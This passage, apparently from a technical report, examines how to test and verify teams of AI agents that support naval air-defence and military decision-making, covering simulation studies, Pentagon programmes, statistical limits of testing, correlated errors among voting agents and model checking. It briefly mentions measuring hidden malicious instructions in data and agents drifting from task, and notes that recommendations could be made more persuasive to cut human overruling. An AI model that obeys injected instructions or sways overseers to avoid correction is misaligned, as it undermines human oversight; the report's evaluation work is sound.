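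Separate execution can lead both ships in the two-missile example to fire at the same missile. This always happens if they share a policy without randomness and the same inputs, and nothing in either distinguishes one ship from the other. The best they can do without such a distinction is to randomise, each choosing the greater threat about 69 per cent of the time, which gives an expected loss of 5.4. Reducing the loss to 3.2 requires a way to distinguish the ships, such as their positions or an agreed number for each ship. Training policies together often produces a convention of this kind, but it may fail when another ship joins the group or one ship's software changes.

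Autenrieb and Ostermann see promise in learned policies for assignment problems that change over time, but consider their use in safety-critical missions limited by the need for large amounts of training data and by results that are hard to interpret. Researchers have also applied learning to satellites that chase or evade one another, but it is hard to know how well those results apply to other conditions. Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026) report in *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* that studies in this field typically test one method in one scenario, often against a passive or random opponent.

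Eddy and colleagues at Stanford University therefore asked when better decision software changes the outcome. They compared planning with simple feedback control, which reacts to the opposing spacecraft's current position and speed, and trained no policies. Their main planner assumes a fixed behaviour for the opponent and samples many possible sequences of engine burns. It then takes a weighted average of the sequences, carries out the first burn of that average and plans again ten seconds later. Each side had one spacecraft, so the study tests decisions against an opponent but not coordination between teammates.

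The researchers simulated two games. In the pursuit game, one craft starts 300 metres from another and has 30 minutes to come within 10 metres of it. In the guarding game, an attacker starts a kilometre from a protected satellite and wins by getting within 50 metres of it, while a guard tries to intercept the attacker first. For each game, the researchers varied the two sides' relative thrust and propellant over 90 combinations and ran 128 encounters for each pairing of policies, always from the same starting positions. They counted a difference between the best planner and the best feedback controller only if it was at least 10 percentage points.

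In pursuit, the choice of software seldom mattered. Against five of the six evaders, it made a difference of at least 10 points in at most 15 of the 90 combinations, and the side with more propellant usually won. Software mattered more in guarding. Against the four attackers that most often got through, the best planning guard beat the best feedback guard by at least 10 points in 56 to 74 of the 90 combinations. When both sides had equal thrust and propellant, the best planning guard stopped 83 per cent of the attacks by the most capable planning attacker, the best feedback guard stopped 1 per cent, and an idle guard stopped none. Propellant did not explain the gap. For example, two feedback guards passed one attacker at 35 to 40 metres, and giving them unlimited propellant changed nothing. A guard that anticipated the attacker's approach to the protected satellite closed to within 9 metres.

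These figures slightly overstate how well both groups perform, because Eddy and colleagues picked the best policy in each group separately for every combination, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with 512 new encounters per combination and got nearly the same counts, so chance is not a serious worry.

Sensor accuracy changed which pursuit method caught more targets. In one closely balanced pursuit, a planner caught 84 per cent of fleeing targets when it knew their exact position and speed. With a sensor whose estimates were off by 3.5 metres on average, it caught 5 per cent, while a simple intercept rule stayed near 30 per cent. A developer who tested only with perfect information would have chosen the planner, although the simple rule caught more targets with that sensor.

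Changing the scoring rules had effects of a similar size. Enlarging the capture distance from 5 to 50 metres raised the best feedback pursuer's score from 13 to 84 per cent but barely changed the planners' scores. In some set-ups, checking for a capture only at the end of each ten-second step, instead of at ten points within it, lowered a planner's score by up to 69 percentage points, because its craft flew past the target between checks.

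The same doubts about sensors, opponents and scoring apply to any claim that a learned policy beats an older method. Eddy and colleagues propose testing learned policies on the same combinations to see whether their advantage holds outside their training conditions. They also leave games with several craft on each side, where communication between teammates could matter, to future work.

### Language models under an orchestrator

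Formulas and learned policies need someone to express the commander's wishes as numbers, whereas a language model can take them as sentences. The watch officer could tell the orchestrator to protect the supply ship first and keep one interceptor back for the next hour, and the orchestrator could pass each instruction to the agent that needs it. However, nothing in the model's design guarantees that its answer minimises any loss, and teams of language-model agents fail often enough in controlled experiments that the teams themselves need measuring.

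Autenrieb and Ostermann, of the German Aerospace Center, tested a language model on assigning interceptors to targets. They used one model as a central coordinator, so their results are evidence about the assignment task rather than about a team of agents. At each decision point, their software sent the model the distances and closing speeds between interceptors and targets, the time before each target would reach a defended site, the threat levels and priorities, and the previous assignment. The model returned a list with one target number for each interceptor. If the reply was malformed, the software queried the model again, and after repeated errors it switched to a classical solver.

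The researchers report one simulated two-dimensional scenario, in which ten interceptors defended three sites and stopped all ten targets, which flew straight. Classical methods performed about as well. The researchers take this as support for the language model, but the evidence is weak because the model may have contributed little. A classical solver or a random draw produced the first assignment, and the prompt told the model to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the solver supplied a good start, a model that simply repeated it would have done well. Rerunning the scenario with the first assignment frozen would show how much the model contributed.

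The automatic checks can pass many poor answers. With ten interceptors and ten targets, about 3.6 million assignments give every target exactly one interceptor, and all of them would pass. Each query took one to two seconds, during which the missile in the invented task group would fly 300 to 600 metres. The model, GPT-4o mini, is small and far behind current ones, so newer models may choose better. They would still need to be compared with classical solvers, which Autenrieb and Ostermann left to later work, and tested against targets that take evasive action.

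They also describe the model as easier to interpret than the classical methods, but their sample reply contradicts itself. It repeats the previous assignment number for number, although according to the explanation beside it, two interceptors have been reassigned. They present the reply as a hypothetical example, so it is not evidence of how often models do this. An officer with 40 seconds may well read only the explanation, so software should check that it matches the numbers before displaying either.

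*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full team of agents for Brazil's navy, army and air force. An orchestrator would take requests from a commander or staff officer, and each of its specialised agents would have access to only some of the data and tools. The agents would assess threats, maintain an account of the situation, compare long-term options such as purchases, and suggest countermeasures. Every recommendation would include the evidence behind it.

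The main safeguard is that a person must approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. The design also excludes autonomous attacks. Agents' permissions depend on the level of use. Agents doing administrative work can query non-sensitive records fairly freely, while agents at the tactical level may see live sensor data but can only issue alerts and suggestions.

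Neither the gate nor the watch officer's power to refuse can catch an error in the picture a recommendation is based on, and both need time to work. The design doesn't set a minimum time.

Braga and colleagues have built no prototype, so there are no results to weigh. Their plan for evaluating one is more specific than most. They would run a simulated joint exercise and measure:

- how much sooner commanders receive options than they do from a human staff
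- how closely the recommendations match courses of action that experts have defined
- what share of recommendations arrive with a complete chain of evidence
- how often malicious instructions hidden in data succeed, and how often the system detects an agent drifting from its task
- how often people overrule the agents, and how long approval takes

Some of these measures could mislead. Scoring recommendations by how well they match the experts' choices penalises good options the experts missed, and a complete chain of evidence can still lead to a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. The plan also treats overruling as a drawback of human oversight, but a developer could reduce overruling just by making recommendations more persuasive.

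### Systems the Pentagon is buying

The US armed forces have several projects of this kind. The Air Force has sought AI services to help operators "match effectors" in its DASH experiments, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*. *Securing America’s Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes how the contractor Scale AI is developing planning agents through Thunderforge. The most ambitious project is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026.

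Agent Network is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in the Department of War's AI strategy. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department names two suppliers. Palantir provides the command-and-control foundation, which also underlies the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company, provides the software that orchestrates the agents. The first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department wants units to draw agents from a common network instead of building their own tools.

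The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Its announcement gives no criteria for passing, no dates and no commitment to publish results. It also omits how many agents there are, how they divide the work, whether they assign weapons by formula or by language model, and what happens when two of them disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the weaknesses found in simulations apply to the system. In a shared network, a fault in one widely used agent could reach many commands at once, whereas a fault in a stand-alone tool would affect only the unit that built it.

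Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, had described the wider programme to Congress a month earlier in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). Stanley listed Indo-Pacific Command as a co-leader of Agent Network and mentioned a related project with European Command to use agents in decision-making. Stanley's case for the existing technology rests on Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and wrote that "the question now is not whether it works". The supporting figures cover users, targets and time saved, but not the share of identifications or recommendations that turned out to be wrong, which a test of decision support would have to measure.

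US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, used orchestrated agents for logistics in the Iran war. It placed data scientists on its operations floor and asked them for a working prototype within 24 hours of hearing about a problem. Vincent (2026) interviewed the command's AI chief for *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* summarises the interview. The team built about 33 tools in the first two weeks and used a Palantir product inside Maven that orchestrates and retrains agents. One tool summarised the previous day's aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds, which had previously taken four or five people hours.

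When tools are built and revised at that pace, testers have little time with any one version, and retraining changes an agent again after they have finished. Staff may have time to notice and correct a wrong cargo summary, whereas the task group's officer has only seconds to catch an error. The official said about half of the 33 tools were still in use, but the published accounts include no independent check of that number or of the time saved.

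## Mathematical limits on what testing can show

Some limits on testing are mathematical and would remain even if the test team had a frozen version of the software and no deadline. Rare failures take many trials to rule out, and the number of combinations of conditions grows faster than anyone can test them. Duplicate agents may fail together, and for many joint decisions nobody can calculate the best answer to compare with the agents' answer. Each limit depends on assumptions, some of which fit the invented task group better than others.

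### Ruling out rare failures

Suppose the five agents get through a series of mock raids without a serious error. If the true chance of a serious error in one raid is p, the chance of n clean raids in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough raids that a system failing at rate p would produce a clean run no more than 5 per cent of the time:

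(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean raids needed | Testing time at 100 seconds a raid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 299 | 8 hours |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 3.5 days |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 9.5 years |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below a given limit, testers need about 3 divided by that limit in failure-free raids. For a limit of 1 per cent, the exact number is 299. If one raid goes wrong, they need 473 raids in total to support the same claim. A system that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would complete 299 raids without a failure only 22 per cent of the time.

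The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times with small changes, and the agents' success depends mainly on the scenario, they have closer to ten trials than 300. Ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent. Trials also stop being independent when agents keep their memory between raids, because an agent that has wrongly learned to ignore small craft to the north carries the mistake into every later raid. Testers can wipe the memory between raids, but then the results cover only agents at the start of a watch. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) points out that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes more testing.

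The trials must also be representative of real attacks. Suppose the agents fail in 30 per cent of raids with many missiles at once and never fail otherwise. If such raids make up 2 per cent of the tests, the failure rate in testing is 0.6 per cent, and the system has about a one in six chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. If they make up 20 per cent of real attacks, the officer faces a failure rate of 6 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, wrote that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. The failure rate can also rise over time, because an enemy who discovers which raids make the agents fail will send more of them.

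Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered one of the most demanding targets, software that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A single copy on test would be expected to run for about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would be expected after 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an older experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

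According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To be much more confident, the observer needs strong grounds for confidence before the test begins, and a developer's record provides only limited support. If all eight of a developer's earlier systems met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the ninth a 90 per cent chance of meeting its target.

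They also give figures from testing a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testing can give confidence in the repaired program only after another long run. If developers retrain agents every few weeks, the count of failure-free raids restarts from zero each time.

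Decision support, however, may not need such extreme targets. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it does not depend on ultra-reliable software, and cite British nuclear industry guidance that barred safety assessors from assuming a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands. They add that a moderately dependable machine can reduce risk where the people it replaces often make mistakes. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check it against the aviation target in 16 days. Air raids are similarly rare inputs, but the agents take far longer than a tenth of a second to process one, and somebody must also judge whether each answer was right.

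Later writers also distinguish between moderate and extreme targets. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

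For the task group, whether testers can rule out a 1 per cent failure rate therefore depends on their budget. Simulated raids can run faster than real ones, and testers can steer a simulation towards rare failures and correct for the bias. Raids with a live officer cannot be sped up. If each takes half an hour including preparation, 2,995 of them would take 62 days of round-the-clock testing.

### Covering combinations of conditions

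Random trials may never include the one combination of conditions that causes trouble. Suppose each of the five agents can be in one of six conditions: normal, late, offline, working from old positions, missing one sensor, or carrying notes from the previous watch. Five agents then have 6⁵ = 7,776 joint conditions, and ten would have 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. At 100 seconds a raid, running each combination once would take nine days for five agents and about 190 years for ten.

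Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the number by covering every combination of a few factors instead of every combination of all of them. Three agents that can each be on time or late have eight joint conditions, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Fusion agent | Identification agent | Allocation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | On time | On time |
| 2 | On time | Late | Late |
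| 3 | Late | On time | Late |
| 4 | Late | Late | On time |

Any two columns of the table contain all four combinations of "on time" and "late". Engineers call such a table a covering array, and its strength is the number of factors it covers jointly, which is two here. These tests will reveal a fault that occurs whenever two particular agents are late, but not one that occurs only when all three are late.

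Any two agents in the task group have 36 possible pairs of conditions, so a suite that covers every pair needs at least 36 tests, and good suites need only a few more. Covering every combination of conditions for any three agents needs at least 216 tests. The reduction in tests, compared with testing every combination for the whole team, grows with the size of the team, because the number of tests needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

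The method is central to one of the few published plans for testing teams of learning agents, *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021). The plan starts from the usual progression from component tests to tests of the assembled system. It adds tests during operation, because the agents may go on learning, and a loop that feeds the results into later designs. Its general rule is to test components exhaustively, since those tests are cheap and a computer can often check the answers, and to test the assembled system sparsely, since those tests are realistic but expensive.

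The plan's example is an imaginary network of satellites that watches shipping. Testers first try the central controller in simulation, adding unusual vessels to historical traffic and varying their type, size, location and country of origin. A high-strength covering array supplies the initial tests, and software adds more where the controller's performance changes sharply or remains uncertain. Next, testers feed simulated inputs to a real satellite on the ground and vary a few broad factors, such as the weather and the presence of an adversary. Finally, teams of ground controllers work with the deployed network. Each team faces several scenarios so that testers can separate the effects of team and scenario. The supply of qualified ground controllers limits the number of these team tests.

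Lanus and colleagues do not report a trial of the framework. They leave open whether low-level results predict mission success, although each level of testing assumes that the systems below it work as expected. If low-level results do not predict mission success, testing the lower levels exhaustively cannot make up for sparse testing at the highest level.

The value of a covering array depends on the assumption that faults involve few factors. This is plausible for conventional software, where a typical line of code checks one or two conditions. It also holds for some of the task group's faults. For example, both ships fire at the same missile when two bids tie and each ship breaks the tie in its own favour, a fault that involves only two factors.

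The premise is less secure for agents built on language models. A model's answer can depend on everything in its input, including the wording of a message, the order in which reports arrived and the length of the agent's memory, so nothing in its construction limits a fault to two or three factors. Testers must also know the factors in advance and divide continuous ones, such as delay, into a few levels. They will miss a threshold that falls between two levels and any factor that nobody listed. Agents that choose their own queries can also create new factors during the test.

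Randomness weakens the guarantee further, because a covering array reveals a fault only if the bad combination causes a failure when testers try it. If a combination causes an error only 20 per cent of the time, testers must run it 14 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error. Repeating each of the 36 tests 14 times takes 504 runs.

The method is still an efficient way to find faults, even when it can't show their absence. Testers can also check its premise. Whenever a raid fails, they can return one condition at a time to normal and repeat the raid until they know how many factors the failure needed. If most failures need one factor, some need two and hardly any need three, the results support the premise for that system. If many need four or five, a suite that covers pairs has probably missed other failures.

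### Voting among duplicate agents

Errors accumulate when agents work in a chain. If each of five agents errs independently 5 per cent of the time and any error spoils the recommendation, 23 per cent of recommendations will be wrong. An obvious remedy is to give the same job to three agents and take the majority answer. If three identification agents each err 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three of them err:

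3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 per cent

Now suppose half of each agent's error comes from a shared cause, such as a gap in the training data of the model they are all built on. In 2.5 per cent of cases all three fail together. In the rest, each errs independently about 2.6 per cent of the time, which brings its total back to 5 per cent:

0.025 + 0.975 × (3 × 0.0256² × 0.9744 + 0.0256³) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 per cent

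Voting now removes less than half of the error, and adding more agents cannot bring the error rate below 2.5 per cent. The component that combines the votes sets another lower limit. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) shows, for a similar vote among three agents, that redundancy cannot reduce the system's failure rate below that of this component. If the orchestrator garbles 1 per cent of the votes it counts, at least 1 per cent of the results will be wrong, however good the agents are.

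*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows mathematically that the correlation between agents' errors is not enough to predict how often a majority vote will be wrong. For example, two teams may both have agents that err 5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. In the first team, a shared cause sometimes makes all the agents fail together. In the second, 15 per cent of contacts are hard to identify, and each agent independently gets a third of those wrong. With three agents, the majority is wrong 2 per cent of the time in the first team and 3.9 per cent in the second. As more agents are added, the first team's rate falls no lower than 1.5 per cent, while the second's approaches zero. Testers therefore need to measure how often the majority fails, which they can do only by counting joint failures.

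The classic experiment on this question concerns missile defence. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two American universities to write the same program separately. It had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

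Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, they recognised that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is zero, but forgot that they also do when it is 180 degrees. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

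Knight and Leveson's result concerned one small program, and they concluded that voting may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Littlewood and Strigini read the later experiments in the same way. They also cite differences in the difficulty of inputs as a reason why versions can fail together even if their programmers share no misconceptions. When one version fails on an input, it is a sign that the next version is also likely to fail on it.

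Experiments also cannot confirm that software versions fail independently at extreme levels of reliability. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would rarely fail together. If two versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who assumes independence will underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

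If each of three agents errs 5 per cent of the time, testing can easily distinguish independent errors from partly shared ones. Over 1,000 labelled contacts, the majority would be wrong about 7 times if the errors were independent and about 27 times if half of each agent's error were shared. Testers of decision support can count these joint failures directly. Without that count, an error rate of 5 per cent per agent is compatible with a majority error rate anywhere from zero to 7.5 per cent. The upper figure, which is worse than using one agent, arises when exactly two agents make the same error every time any agent errs.

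Evidence so far suggests that using language models from different suppliers does not guarantee different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Because the measure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, it doesn't show how often that happens and cannot be used as the shared fraction in the arithmetic above. It is still relevant to what the officer sees, because agents that make the same mistake produce a confident majority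 instead of the visible disagreement that different mistakes would produce.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. However, each error was the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, so some of the correlation would appear even if the models shared no flaws.

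Building systems on the same foundation model does not always make them fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but that sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Systems failed together more when their developers had trained only a small final layer than when they had adjusted the whole model. Those models were small and are now old, so the finding is mainly a reason to test the particular agents instead of assuming that their failures are either independent or identical.

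Agents' votes also stop being independent if the agents confer first. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which member of their team had caused a failure. On a benchmark with a team of trading agents, reading one another's self-assessments before voting cut accuracy by 49 percentage points for two of the three models tested, and unanimous votes became much more common. If the task group's identification agents discuss a contact before they vote, the officer should give their agreement less weight.

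*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and found that the AI programmers could produce enough separate versions at low cost. Developers of a conventional component, such as the interceptor-allocation program, could therefore commission many versions and count how often the versions fail together on the developers' own test cases.

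### Marking decisions without an answer key

Counting errors requires an oracle, which is a way to determine whether an output was correct. A recorder on the target drone may be enough to check the label given to a contact. For a joint decision, the natural standard is the best decision the agents could have made with the information each of them had, but finding it usually takes too much computation.

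A plan for separate agents has to specify what each one does after every possible sequence of observations, so the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose each of two ships sees one of two things at each step and chooses between two actions. To make three decisions, a ship needs one instruction for the start, two for after the first observation and four for after the second. With two choices for each of these seven instructions, a ship has 128 possible plans, and the pair has 16,384 joint plans. With five decisions, each ship needs 31 instructions, and the pair has about 4.6 billion billion joint plans.

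Clever algorithms can skip most of these plans in some problems, but not in all. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that when two or more agents have separate, partial views, the time any algorithm needs to find the best plan in the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. No algorithm can therefore solve those cases in a practical time as they grow. The theorem applies to exact solutions, worst cases, and agents that cannot pool everything they see. If the ships' links worked perfectly and instantly, the agents could act as one decision-maker and this source of difficulty would disappear, though assigning interceptors would still be hard.

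Using the best centralised decision as the standard instead can be unfair. In the two-missile example, a central planner that sends one interceptor to each missile has an expected loss of 3.2. If the links fail and nothing distinguishes the two ships, the lowest expected loss their agents can achieve is 5.4. A tester who compared them with the central planner would blame the software for the extra 2.2, which no software could have avoided under those conditions.

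The outcome of a single raid is also an unreliable guide to whether the decision was right. Sending one interceptor to each missile is correct in that example, but each interceptor has only a 0.8 chance of success, so at least one missile gets through in 36 per cent of raids. A bad decision can also turn out well. Averaging over many simulated raids evens out the luck and gives a good estimate of the expected loss, but it doesn't show how much lower that loss could have been.

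Other substitutes have known weaknesses. Some engineers in the 1980s proposed running two versions of a program and accepting an answer as correct if both gave it. Knight and Leveson warned that this hides the faults the versions share. Using one language model to mark another has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Lanus and colleagues accept that testers may be unable even to define correct behaviour for a whole team in changing conditions.

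An imperfect oracle also weakens the evidence from clean trials. If the oracle detects only half of all serious errors, 299 apparently clean raids rule out only a failure rate of 2 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. Testers can estimate the share of errors it misses by planting known errors and counting how many it catches, though planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones.

Testers can judge many decisions without knowing the best one. They can calculate exact answers for small raids, as Mammadov and colleagues did when they checked their auction on problems small enough to try every assignment. On larger raids, the best centralised decision sets a limit that no team can beat on average, so agents that come close to it must be doing well. Some errors are obvious without calculation, such as recommending an interceptor that has already been launched.

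### What the arguments do not prove

These limits do not show that teams of agents are unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches of the American Bell system, which contained complex software and reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were from years of use by millions of callers, but a defensive system that faces a real raid once in several years cannot build up such a record.

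These limits apply to human staffs too. No navy tests a watch team on 2,995 raids before trusting it, and officers trained at the same school may share blind spots. Comparing the agents with a human staff can take far fewer trials than proving that either is nearly perfect. If the agents err in 5 per cent of raids and the staff in 20 per cent, fewer than 100 raids with each would usually reveal the difference, provided the test raids resemble real ones.

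Most of these limits also concern testing in which testers give a system inputs and check its outputs without using knowledge of how it works. A proof about the program can cover every combination of conditions at once. If engineers prove that the allocation agent never proposes an interceptor that has already been fired, the result holds for all 60 million joint conditions of a ten-agent team, and no test raids are needed. Littlewood and Strigini caution that such a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. In the interceptor example, the proof would depend on the ship's count of its remaining interceptors being correct.

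## Formal proof and runtime monitors

A formal proof establishes that every possible run of a formal model of a multi-agent system obeys a rule written in logic. A runtime monitor enforces the same kind of rule by checking each output before anyone acts on it, so engineers need to formally verify the monitor but not the agents.

### Searching every state

Model checking is the most popular way to obtain such a proof by computer. It needs a property that should hold in every run and a model that lists the states each part of the system can be in and the steps between them. Suppose ships A and B each have an allocation agent. The property could be the navy's rule that the two agents never commit interceptors to the same threat unless one has acknowledged the other's claim.

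In the first design, an agent sends a claim, waits five seconds and commits unless a rival claim arrives. Each agent is undecided, waiting, committed or standing down, and each direction of the radio link is empty or carries either a claim or an acknowledgement. That gives at most 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. The model checker starts with both agents undecided and the link empty, follows every possible step, and tests the rule in each new state until no new states appear. Here it finds a violation and prints the steps that led there:

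1. Ship A sends a claim.
2. Ship B sends a claim before ship A's arrives.
3. Ship A's wait ends and it commits.
4. Ship B's wait ends and it commits.

Such a list is called a counterexample. Testers could run hundreds of raids before two claims happened to cross like this.

Suppose the designers now let an agent commit only after the other ship has acknowledged its claim and stood down, and give ship A priority if two claims cross. The search finds no violation, which proves the rule for this model. However, the design fails a second property, that some ship eventually commits to every threat. If the link drops, no acknowledgement arrives, and both ships wait while the missile approaches. Letting ship A fire without an acknowledgement would satisfy both properties as long as ship A is working. But if ship B stops receiving messages from ship A, it cannot tell whether ship A has sunk or the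 link has failed, and no change to the protocol can give it that information.

With three ships, the same model has up to 46,656 combinations, and with five it has about 3.6 trillion. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) describes this growth, called state-space explosion, as the main obstacle to using model checking in practice. The paper reduces the model by merging states that differ only in details irrelevant to the property being checked. For the acknowledgement rule, the model might only need to record whether a launcher has any interceptors, not how many. If the smaller model allows every behaviour of the original, a proof that something never happens in the smaller model also holds for the original.

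### Agents written as rules

Researchers have applied model checking mostly to agents that follow written rules. Such an agent stores beliefs and goals and acts on them using plans its programmers wrote, such as "if you have a position to take and believe you are elsewhere, request a route". Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, checked programs of this kind that controlled satellites flying in formation. They ran the checker on the program itself, which is slower than checking a separate model but avoids the risk that the model differs from the program.

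The developers had already tested the satellite software by using a "gremlin" agent to insert hardware faults in simulation and by pushing physical test craft off course by hand. The checker still found cases that the tests had missed, such as a thruster reporting a fault again just after the satellite's agent had repaired it. The team added plans to handle these cases.

| What the checker established, under stated assumptions | States | Time |
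|---|---|---|
| The leader never believes it has given two of four satellites the same position | 1,563 | 11 minutes |
| If all four respond, the leader can move them from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| One satellite whose thrusters can fail either holds its position or detects a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |

Dennis and colleagues had to leave things out to keep these systems small. They excluded thruster failures from the runs with several satellites. For one property of a single satellite, they allowed only one of its three thrusters to fail, because the full version was too large to build in a reasonable time. They checked one agent at a time against every combination of the inputs they had selected, then combined the results by logical deduction. Each combined result depends on stated assumptions, such as that every satellite responds to the leader.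 The checks also excluded malicious agents and corrupted messages, which a navy would have to expect. More than a decade later, *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) still lists inefficiency among the drawbacks of checkers for rule-based agents.

The property in the first row of the table concerns what the leader believes, so two satellites could still end up in the same place if a sensor was wrong. Dennis and colleagues chose this kind of property because it lets them check decisions without modelling the physical world, and someone else can prove the physical part separately. In their cruise-control example, other researchers had already proved that a formula for the distance between cars prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two proofs rule out a collision if the sensors are accurate and the car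 responds as modelled.

### Knowledge and fleets of any size

Some checkers can test what an agent knows, which is a stricter standard than belief. In the logic they use, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every state that would look the same to that agent. After ship A sends its claim, it does not know whether ship B has received it, because everything would look the same to ship A if the message had been lost. The navy could therefore require ship A to commit only when it knows that ship B has not. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) names several tools, including MCMAS and MCK, that check such properties for a fixed number of agents.

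A proof for three ships does not cover a fourth that joins later. For identical agents, researchers look for a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more cannot change the result. If the cutoff for a claims protocol were four, checking groups of up to four ships would also give the result for 40. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) extends this idea to properties about what agents know and describes the approach as particularly suitable for auctions and negotiations. A cutoff does not always exist. The 2021 method does not need one and is fully automatic, but it may run forever without an answer. Its reported successes include the muddy children puzzle, in which children work out from one another's silence whether their own foreheads are dirty.

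These methods could apply to allocation agents that run the same bidding program on every ship, but not to the task group's five agents, because each has a different job. A language-model agent also has no written plans for a checker to examine.

### Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is also an exact mathematical function, so engineers can prove properties of it, at least when it is small. The best-known early case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a table of about two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

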